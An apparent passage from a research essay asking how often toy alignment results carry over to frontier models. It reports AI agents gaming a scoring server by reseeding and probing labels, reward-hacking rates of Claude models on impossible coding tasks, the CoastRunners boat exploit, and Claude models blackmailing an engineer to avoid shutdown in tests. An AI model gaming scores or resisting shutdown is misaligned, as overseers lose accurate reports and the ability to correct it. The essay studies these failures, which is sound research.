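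Then they tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These were much less like the test, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Using a realistic model helped because the developers could apply the result directly in production. Training data that closely resembled the test were less useful, since they could lower the measured rate without fixing much else.

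### The boat that would not finish the race

The reward hacking story is different because nobody claims that a method carried over. In CoastRunners, a boat racing game, players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

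DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as an example of badly designed shaping rewards, which are extra points meant to guide an agent towards a goal. Such points are safe if they depend on a measure of progress and the agent loses them when it goes back. An agent that gains 10 points by moving forward and loses 10 by returning gains nothing by circling, whereas the CoastRunners boat got points from the targets on every lap.

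Language models now do something similar. When their reward depends on passing tests, they can write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Anthropic measured this in several Claude models for the Opus 4.5 system card. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly, so cheating was the only way to pass.

| Model | Hacking on tasks prone to it | Impossible tasks, no warning | Impossible tasks, told not to hack |
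|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

These rates are weak evidence about inoculation prompting, since Anthropic had adopted it before training any of the four models, but they show that the problem persists. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hacking rate on impossible programming problems as 37.5% without a warning and 20% with one, compared with 45% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the Mythos rates as lower than those of all previous models, although Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 30% in the earlier card. Either the tasks or the list of models must have changed, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be read as a single trend.

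The general pattern of raising a measured reward in ways people did not intend did recur, but several of the things that matter most in language models have no counterpart in the boat. A language model can follow an instruction not to cheat, though the table shows that this helps but is not enough. It can also be influenced by what it reads. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments in which training on documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to hack could raise or lower the rate of hacking. Tan and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking can also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

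The boat example was a correct forecast, but not a very risky one. People had long known that workers paid according to a measure will game it, and by 1998 an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle had already gone round in circles for much the same reason. Clark and Amodei referred readers to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for a longer discussion. Language models would have cheated on their tests even if no one had trained the boat agent.

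An early warning deserves credit if it leads someone to prepare sooner. The post recommended remedies, including human demonstrations and human feedback, and Amodei co-wrote the Atari paper on human preferences that appeared the following year. But that line of research was already under way, since Christiano had been writing about it in 2015. The boat gave people a memorable picture of the problem, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it.

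| Small experiment | Kind of transfer | Evidence that it deserves credit |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition, 2022 | Ideas and skills | Moderate. Some of the same people led the later work, but dictionary learning was already a standard method |
| Sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model, 2023 | The method works for finding features; Anthropic adopted it for audits in 2025 and 2026 | Strong for the step to Claude 3 Sonnet, weak for any gain in safety |
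| Inoculation prompting, 2025 | The method works in supervised fine-tuning; Anthropic adopted it for reinforcement learning | Weak for the published papers, because adoption came first; unknown for unpublished experiments |
| CoastRunners boat, 2016 | The phenomenon recurs | Strong for the recurrence, weak for any influence on what developers did |

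## Which toy results did not carry over?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had almost solved a small alignment problem, and added that one of the agents' methods had made no measurable difference to a production model. The same people rarely report both a success on a toy problem and a failure to carry it over.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. To study this now, researchers let a weak language model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the researchers check whether the student ends up better than its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains the usual score, the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Written as a formula, it is

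PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and c is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. If the teacher's labels get it to 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

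That figure needs some discounting because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data also served to choose the winner, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents exploited this by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest run, or by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn the correct label. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected, but even a winner that did not cheat is the best of many attempts on one test, which is small-scale survivorship bias.

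In a fairer test on new data, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. That method relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

### What happened on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

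The announcement calls this the agents' "most effective method". The technical account calls it one of their top-performing ideas and lists it with a PGR of 0.78, so it was apparently not the method that reached 0.97. The scores of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.47 and the null result that followed therefore probably come from two methods rather than one.

Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak for the method to correct many labels, which helps explain the result. The method treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong and weighs it against the strong model's own preference. As an invented example, suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7), or about 1.7, so A has a 63% chance and the method changes the label to A. If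 the strong model had given A only 55%, the odds would be 0.52, A's chance would drop to 34%, and the method would keep the teacher's mistaken label.

Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method that asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token. Wen and colleagues suspect that the scoring method caused the failure, since letting the model reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but nobody has shown this. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence about other methods, but it is fairly good evidence that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee success in production.

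### A second study, with larger models

Results carried over better in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The agents trained models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour per method. The researchers then applied one chosen method per failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

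The methods were chosen partly on their results on that benchmark, so those results slightly overstate how well they work. Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model and looks for bad behaviour, was not used to choose them. On Petri, the methods also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison, at both sizes.

The agents' target may explain some of the difference from April. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third averages 60% but scores zero. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise. The April agents had worked on a single chat task.

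The step up in size was modest, though. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, and it would take three successive 4.7-fold increases to reach a factor of 100. The study also tested a production-grade model, using Claude Sonnet 5 agents to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents tried their ideas directly on the large model, so this experiment did not test whether results carry over from a small one.

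Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Another promising result had faded during that kind of training a few months earlier.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave as this text describes. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then gave them thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between.

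| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used to write the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The first column is a test that favours the method, because the team had written thousands of documents around each question. The good stories helped just as much in the second column, where the questions had no matching documents. The benefit also lasted through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

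In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned stories from Tice's team, another on the same amount of the misaligned stories, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on reasoning problems such as mathematics and code. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the stories.

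On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored much better than Tice's models. On tests of ordinary chat, the copies trained on good and bad stories scored about the same on all but two. The exceptions were a blackmail test, where the good stories led to less blackmail, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the bad stories led to better answers. On agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks and has chances to cheat or break rules covertly, the average scores did not differ significantly.

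More oddly, models trained on either set of stories did at least as well on every chat test as models trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. The small models had shown a hint of this. Tice and colleagues reported that, after fine-tuning, the model trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some of the benefit is real but doesn't come from the model imitating the characters in the stories.

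OpenAI changed the model's size, the amount of text, the later training and the way the model answered, so nobody can say which change mattered most. It also tried only one kind of document. Anthropic has proposed another kind, which explains the content of a model's written specification and the reasons for it. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the organisation behind the original study, claims that frontier developers now use such techniques in production, but concedes that the techniques are "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

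### How 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens

A controlled experiment from September 2026 suggests why later training can override earlier reading. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the largest model (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

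The researchers next replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. So few decisions could have a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives and favoured neither. Real training data is also likely to contain a few examples that favour the wrong motive.

The altered charter model still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change. Reading the charter made a 34-point difference under supervised training, but only an 8-point difference when the team used reinforcement learning on a smaller model that answered without reasoning first.

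The fictional shipping company is also a toy setting. Baines and colleagues say that their methods may not match what frontier companies do, and a negative toy result is no more likely to carry over than a positive one. But their experiment and OpenAI's support the same conclusion, even though the tasks were very different.

### The toy programmes of 2016 to 2019

Researchers who worked on the Atari experiments, the field's most famous toy success, produced other toy results at about the same time, and those results have turned out very differently. Amodei, who co-wrote both Atari papers, also co-wrote the first papers on debate, iterated amplification and Safety Gym. Christiano co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, and Leike led the work on gridworlds.

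In one gridworld from 2017, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it will stay for good. The visible reward counts only steps and reaching the goal, while a hidden score also deducts points for the stuck box. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 to penalise such side effects by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened had it done nothing:

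new reward = r − β × (average loss of reachable situations)

Suppose an idle agent could still bring about 20 arrangements of the board, and only 12 of them remain possible after the push. The average loss is 8/20, or 0.4. With β at 10, the penalty for the push is 4 points, so a detour that loses 2 points becomes the better choice. This penalty worked on small boards, and Turner and colleagues later extended a related one to a more complicated grid game. Neither penalty seems to have had a serious test on a frontier model. It's not obvious how to run one, since an agent answering email has no list of reachable situations and doing nothing can itself do harm.

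Safe interruptibility is the problem of building an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that the answer can depend on a detail of the learning rule. Suppose an agent's next step is worth 10 if it carries on and 2 if someone interrupts it, which happens half the time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the step by the best available action, so its estimate is 10 and the agent has no reason to avoid the step. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, so its estimate averages 6 and the agent learns to go another way. The theorem still holds, but it concerns agents that learn from their own interruptions. Today's language models have usually finished training before anyone switches them off, and they can get the idea of resisting from text. The concern has carried over better than the solution. In tests, Claude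 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out alone. In their experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset by revealing one pixel at a time to a small neural network that acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment didn't involve human judges or language. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tried debate with language models, which argued about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind got more mixed results the same year. Debate beat advice from a single model, but its advantage over a judge working alone depended on the task. These results support debate as an aid to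 judgement, but whether it can safely train a frontier model is still open.

Iterated amplification, also from 2018, breaks a hard question into easier ones. The model answers these, a simple procedure combines the answers, and the model trains on the result so it can answer harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested it on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned them without ever seeing correct answers to the full problems, though it learned modestly more slowly. In 2021 an OpenAI team used a similar decomposition to summarise whole books with GPT-3, by summarising passages and then summarising those summaries. The team kept the idea of splitting up a task so that people can check the parts, but the full cycle remains unproven on questions nobody can answer.

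In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, simulated robots had to reach targets while keeping collisions and other accidents below a limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that a simple approach beat a more specialised one. It subtracts λ times a measure of accidents from the reward, raising λ when the robot exceeds its limit and lowering it when the robot is within it. Most language model work dropped the original problem, because chatbots don't move through physical space, but the method remained useful. In 2023 Dai and colleagues at Peking University used it to balance separate scores for helpfulness and harm when training a 7-billion-parameter language model. They didn't need Safety Gym for this, because the underlying mathematics is much older.

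### The gridworlds return

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of all nine original gridworlds. On Boat Race, a small circuit with arrows that give points, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of going round, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Qwen also scored very well on the interruption test, which would count as a success on the safety score alone. But it did so because it mistook the square marked I, where interruptions happen, for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, once shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

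One can fairly object to calling all the failures reward hacking, since the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score on Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. So ignorance of the goal caused some of the trouble, but not all of it. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward without improving the hidden score, and sometimes lowered the hidden score.

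Çağatan and Zhao have revived the set of problems, but the remedies they tried, such as different prompts and more varied exploration, are general adjustments to training rather than the side-effect penalties of 2018.

| Toy result | What became of it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Label correction from the April 2026 study | Tested in production training, with no measurable gain in one trial |
| Methods from the August 2026 study | Hold on models of up to 14 billion parameters; pending beyond that |
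| Stories about aligned AI | Tested on a larger model; a smaller effect on similar questions, none on average in agentic tests |
| Side-effect penalties | Apparently never tested at scale |
| Safe interruptibility | Solution largely irrelevant to current systems; the problem recurs |
| Debate | Works in some tests with language models; pending as a way to train frontier models |
| Iterated amplification | Decomposition works for book summaries; full method pending |
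| Constrained exploration | Method revived in a small language model |
| Gridworlds | Revived as tests for language models |

Only two rows describe a test at scale that went badly, and neither is a complete failure. The number of failures depends a good deal on whether unproven methods are coded as failures, which would favor critics of toy work, or as pending, which would favor its defenders.

### When a failure is only early

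Christiano gave the best example of the difficulty in his 2023 exchange with Habryka. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Outsiders estimate that Curie had about 7 billion parameters, so the models would have needed nearer 700 billion. He added that most of the work meant to follow RLHF hadn't gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later.

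A researcher who tested debate on Curie would have accurately recorded a failure, but that result would have been misleading about the method. Testing on small models can lead researchers to reject good ideas as well as accept bad ones. In the April 2026 study, approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

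Christiano thought the most compelling argument against the impact of his own work was that researchers could have waited for better models and, in the meantime, worked on methods that suited the ones they had. Saying that a method was tried too early can also excuse any failure, unless its defenders say beforehand how large a model it needs. Christiano had at least named a size, so he could tell that he had been wrong.

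### Why so few failures are published

Failures often go unpublished, partly because they are harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that a method can work, but a failure may be due to the method, the model, a bug or poor settings, and ruling these out can take longer than the original experiment. The researchers who tried label correction on Sonnet 4, for example, suspected their own set-up. Researchers can usually make better use of their time by moving on than by proving that a disappointing idea is bad. Investigating a failure also brings less reward. Wen and colleagues remark that researchers typically publish only the final success and leave out the promising ideas that failed along the way.

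Companies have further reasons not to publish a full account of a failed production trial. It would reveal how they train their models and help competitors avoid the same mistake. OpenAI did publish its midtraining results as early negative findings, hoping to prompt more research. More often, companies give a failure one paragraph in a report about something else, as happened with the Sonnet 4 trial.

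Other attempts become public only years later, when someone has a reason to describe them. Christiano and Radford's 2017 LSTM prototype is known because Christiano mentioned it while defending RLHF, after RLHF had succeeded. If RLHF had failed entirely on language models, he would have had no such history to write, and the prototype would probably have stayed unknown. A success rate based on published results leaves attempts that stay unknown out of the denominator.

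Automated research may preserve more records of failed attempts. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods and posted each result to a shared forum. They had to describe and justify each method in a short paper before seeing its result, and they couldn't revise the paper afterwards. But those records cover attempts on small models. Outsiders will still learn about a failed production trial only if the company discloses it.

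## How far off can a success rate be when failures are forgotten?

People who estimate how often toy results carry over usually rely on the examples they remember, and successes are easier to remember than failures. The error in their estimate depends on three numbers: p, the true share of toy results that succeed; s, the chance that people remember a success; and f, the chance that they remember a failure.

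Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has produced 1,000 toy results and 5% of them succeeded. People remember 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, which makes 45 of the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures. Someone who honestly goes through everything the field remembers will conclude that toy work succeeds about half the time. In general,

remembered rate = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

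With these figures it is 0.045 / 0.0925, or about 49%, nearly ten times the true rate.

The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

remembered odds = (s / f) × true odds

The bias in the remembered odds of success depends only on the ratio s/f. If a field forgets nine-tenths of both its successes and its failures, the remembered success rate is still correct on average. In the example, s/f is 18, which turns true odds of 1 to 19 into remembered odds of 18 to 19.

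| True success rate | Remembered rate if s/f is 2 | If s/f is 18 | If s/f is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 82% | 96% |

A researcher who remembers about as many successes as failures could therefore be working in a field where 5% of toy results succeed, or one where 1% do. To tell which, we would need to know s/f, and nobody has measured it for alignment. Unpublished failures raise the ratio, but successes get lost too. A company may use a method in production without telling anyone, and a widely used method can become so ordinary that nobody thinks of it as a result. Both lower s, so the ratio may be smaller than critics of toy work suppose.

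A list of famous successes is the extreme case. It leaves out failures by design, so f is zero and the remembered rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. Ten successes could come from 12 ideas, a success rate of 83%, or from 200, a rate of 5%. A longer list doesn't help, because fifteen successes could come from 18 attempts or from 300. Either list proves only that the rate is above zero, which a single success would also prove. Estimating the rate requires knowing the number of attempts. Wald could work back from the returning bombers only because he knew how many had set out.

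### A list of ideas that worked on MNIST

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a LessWrong post from around the end of 2025, contains a real list of this kind. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Irving's team used to test debate, is one of the smallest standard tasks in machine learning. The post's rule of thumb is that good ideas "omniscale", meaning they work at every model size and in every domain, so a method meant for powerful future AI should also work on MNIST. It advises researchers to drop ideas that fail there and move those that work to a more realistic setting. It adds that success on MNIST isn't enough, and that anyone who presents MNIST results as evidence for a method should also give a plausible argument that it would work on real systems.

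The author considers the track record the strongest argument for the rule. Experiments on MNIST helped establish major results, including convolutional networks, the Adam optimizer, generative adversarial networks, dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them) and the existence of adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a network). But because this list omits failures, it is weak evidence of how often MNIST results carry over. Researchers have tried a great many ideas on MNIST, and nobody knows how many worked there and nowhere else.

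It would be unfair to stop there, because the rule of thumb depends on different numbers. Let a be the chance that an idea which works at scale also works on MNIST, and b the chance that an idea which fails at scale works on MNIST anyway. Among the ideas that pass the MNIST test, the share that will work at scale is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The formula for selective memory also applies to testing ideas on MNIST before trying them at scale. Selective memory misleads people because they don't know it has filtered the results, but a deliberate filter can be useful. Suppose that 5 ideas in 100 would work at scale, and that 90% of those and half of the others pass on MNIST. Then 52 ideas pass, and on average 4.5 of them are good. A team that tried every idea at full scale would need 20 trials for each success, while a team that tried only the ideas that passed would need about 12. The test takes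 little compute, since the author's code trains 256 models in 15 seconds on one graphics processor. But if 90% of the bad ideas also pass, the team would need 20 trials again.

A commenter on *Omniscaling to MNIST* objects, in effect, that a is too low and b too high. MNIST is so easy that a method about as simple as logistic regression can solve it. Many good ideas start to work only on harder problems, so they would fail the test, while "lots of things only work on mnist and other very easy datasets". The commenter still favours starting small, but with a slightly harder dataset, which takes little more time because most of the computing time on MNIST is overhead.

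The commenter doesn't count the ideas that worked only on MNIST, so neither side has measured a or b. To measure a, someone would have to list ideas that work at scale, without regard to MNIST, and try each on MNIST. The post's list can't be used for this because the author chose ideas that had already worked on MNIST.

Inoculation prompting would fail the test, since a digit classifier can't follow an instruction. The section "The omniscaling assumption is false" covers cases like this. Effective learners exploit patterns in their own domain, and language has structure that images of digits lack. Some things worth studying, such as introspection or AI systems that do AI research, appear only in large models. The author also suspects that some of the researchers behind the famous MNIST results spent too long on one toy problem, and says that many of those results now seem irrelevant to understanding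 language models. These caveats, which come from the person who compiled the list, considerably reduce its weight as evidence.

A shorter list in the post is better evidence because it at least has a denominator. The post's author had been a core contributor to three AI safety projects, and MNIST played an important part in all three. The first, gradient routing, controls which parts of a network learn from which data. It passed its first MNIST test within hours, and experiments on language models followed over the next few months. In the second, on making models forget, the team trained a network to behave almost exactly like one that had never seen certain MNIST digits, but it still relearned those digits much more easily. Experiments on language models later gave essentially the same result. In the third, on subliminal learning, a language model picked up another model's preferences from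 strings of numbers that the other model had generated. The language model result came first, and the team then used MNIST to check that the effect wasn't specific to language models.

The three-out-of-three record covers only one person's successful projects, and "carrying over" here means that language models behaved similarly in experiments, which is far short of adoption. The record also omits ideas that the author rejected because of MNIST. In 2022 the author decided not to pursue reverse-engineering neural networks from the ground up, after concluding that it wouldn't work on an MNIST network. If that decision was a mistake, it wouldn't show up in the record, because it left no failed experiment to count.

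### What became of 101 medical promises

Medical researchers have counted more carefully. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) began with 101 articles from six major basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly stated that its finding promised a new treatment or means of prevention. Because they selected articles for their promises, their count included the promises that came to nothing.

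By October 2002, 27 of the 101 findings had led to at least one published randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. Nineteen had led to a trial with a favourable result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and doctors were using only one of those extensively. The success rate is therefore 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on what counts as success. A finding that had no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one. Clinical testing came about eight times as fast when an article had an author who worked in industry. Companies may pick better prospects or may just have the money to run trials.

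Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, collected 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews. Of the 281 first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% regulatory approval. Among therapies that reached each stage, the median times were 5, 7 and 10 years respectively.

The 5% approval rate depends heavily on the mix of diseases in the sample. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, and regulators had approved only 1% of those. Among the other 115, the rate works out to about 10%.

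Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human studies. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, they compared the share of positive results in clinical studies with the share in animal studies, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. A therapy with positive results in 80% of its animal studies and 69% of its clinical studies would have this ratio. This doesn't mean that a therapy that works in animals has an 86% chance of working in people. The ratio also covers only therapies that somebody thought worth testing in people. The share of positive results fell from 79% in animal studies to 62% in clinical studies of all kinds and 50% in randomized trials.

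Even the 5% may be too high, because researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where some therapy has already succeeded. Ineichen and colleagues name this as their most important limitation. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) point out in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* that the commonly cited rate of about 20% mixes entry into a trial with approval.

Animal experiments can also get credit they don't deserve. For 49 of the therapies, the first published animal experiment came after the first clinical trial, so it can't have led to the trial. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not. If one of the treatments tried in humans had then cured people,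 the animal results would have deserved little credit for its selection.

Working backwards from successes gives a very different impression. In 1976 Comroe and Dripps reported that 40% of the articles they judged essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim. According to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of such research, Grant and colleagues later used a revised method and found that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic. Even if the 40% is right, it measures the share of important work that began as basic research, while the figures for the 101 promises measure the share of basic findings that led to something. Basic research could supply 40% of the work behind medical advances while only 1% of its promising findings came into wide use.

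### Network designs and optimizers that lost their advantage

Machine learning has its own counts, which are closer to alignment because they concern neural networks. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why developers had adopted so few of the many proposed improvements to the transformer. They rebuilt dozens of these in one codebase, starting from a model with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings fixed.

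Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas developed in the same codebase. To check whether it had rebuilt the others badly, the team wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Fixed settings might also have handicapped some designs, so the team tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer, but none matched the ordinary model.

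Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 (29%) finished pretraining with a lower loss than the ordinary model, though some of the margins are tiny. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of meaningful improvements at only about five. The experiment shows how well ideas survive a move to another team's code and tasks, but not how well they survive an increase in scale, because nearly all the models were built around the same baseline size.

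Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to the transformer at scale, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Even if none of the changes did anything, the usual 5% threshold would give a 62% chance (1 − 0.95^19) of at least one false positive, so the team also applied a stricter threshold. Six changes looked like improvements by the usual threshold and two by the stricter one. At 3 billion parameters, one of those two broke down in training on all three attempts, leaving one successful change out of 19.

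That count is harsh because every change had to work with the same settings, and some might have done better with their own. In the same experiment, seven changes that had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline again. Their order changed a good deal, and the one that ranked seventh overall at the smaller size came first at the larger. The small models were a decent guide to whether a change would help but a poor guide to which would help most, though the larger models had only 2.5 times as many parameters.

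Judging a change by prediction loss alone could also hide a serious failure. One change raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but lowered its average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning by 16 percentage points.

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, provide a more direct test of scale. Adam, one of the MNIST successes, is an optimizer, and its descendant AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Many papers have offered replacements that they claim are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care and compared them at four sizes. (This Wen is not the one who led the weak-to-strong study.)

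Part of the claimed advantage came from comparing rivals with a poorly tuned AdamW. In a training recipe that several of these papers had used, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made it up to twice as fast, so a rival could appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best rivals' advantage also shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

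Other researchers dispute the shrinkage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports speed-ups of around 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the training settings are scaled correctly with model size. If this is correct, the optimizers still work in larger models but need different settings. The label-correction method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 may be a similar case, since its researchers blamed how they had scored the answers.

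### How well these counts apply to alignment

| Count | What it followed | Loosest success rate | Strictest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 promising basic findings | 27% reached a randomized trial | 1% came into extensive use |
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 therapies tested in animals | 50% reached a human study | 5% won approval |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 transformer variants | 29% lowered the loss | About 10%, if five were meaningful |
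| Zhao and colleagues | 19 transformer changes | 32% passed the usual threshold | 5% passed the stricter one and trained at 3 billion parameters |

None of these figures, including those in the last column, is an estimate of how often toy alignment work succeeds.

The medical rates are probably too low for alignment in one respect, because a drug needs years of trials and a regulator's approval, whereas a developer can try inoculation prompting by adding a sentence to the training data. They may be too high in another respect, because human bodies worked the same way in 2002 as in 1983, while the language models of 2022 had little in common with the Atari agents of 2017. Medicine also keeps better records, since licences are public and many trials are published in journals. The most useful practice to borrow from medicine is choosing the cases before looking at the outcomes.

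The transformer studies are closer in subject, but a new network design has to beat one that researchers have refined for years. Many alignment methods have no such rival, so a modest idea has more room to help. But an alignment method can look successful because the test misses the problem, as with the model that still recited its charter in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues. The studies also count only methods, so they provide no evidence about how often a phenomenon from a toy setting recurs in large models.

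The optimizer study is the best comparison for scale because it tests the same methods at several model sizes, though its largest models were still far smaller than frontier models. It also suggests that a yes-or-no count is too crude, since a method can keep working while its benefit shrinks, as happened in OpenAI's test of stories about well-behaved AI.

### When a 2% chance is a good bet

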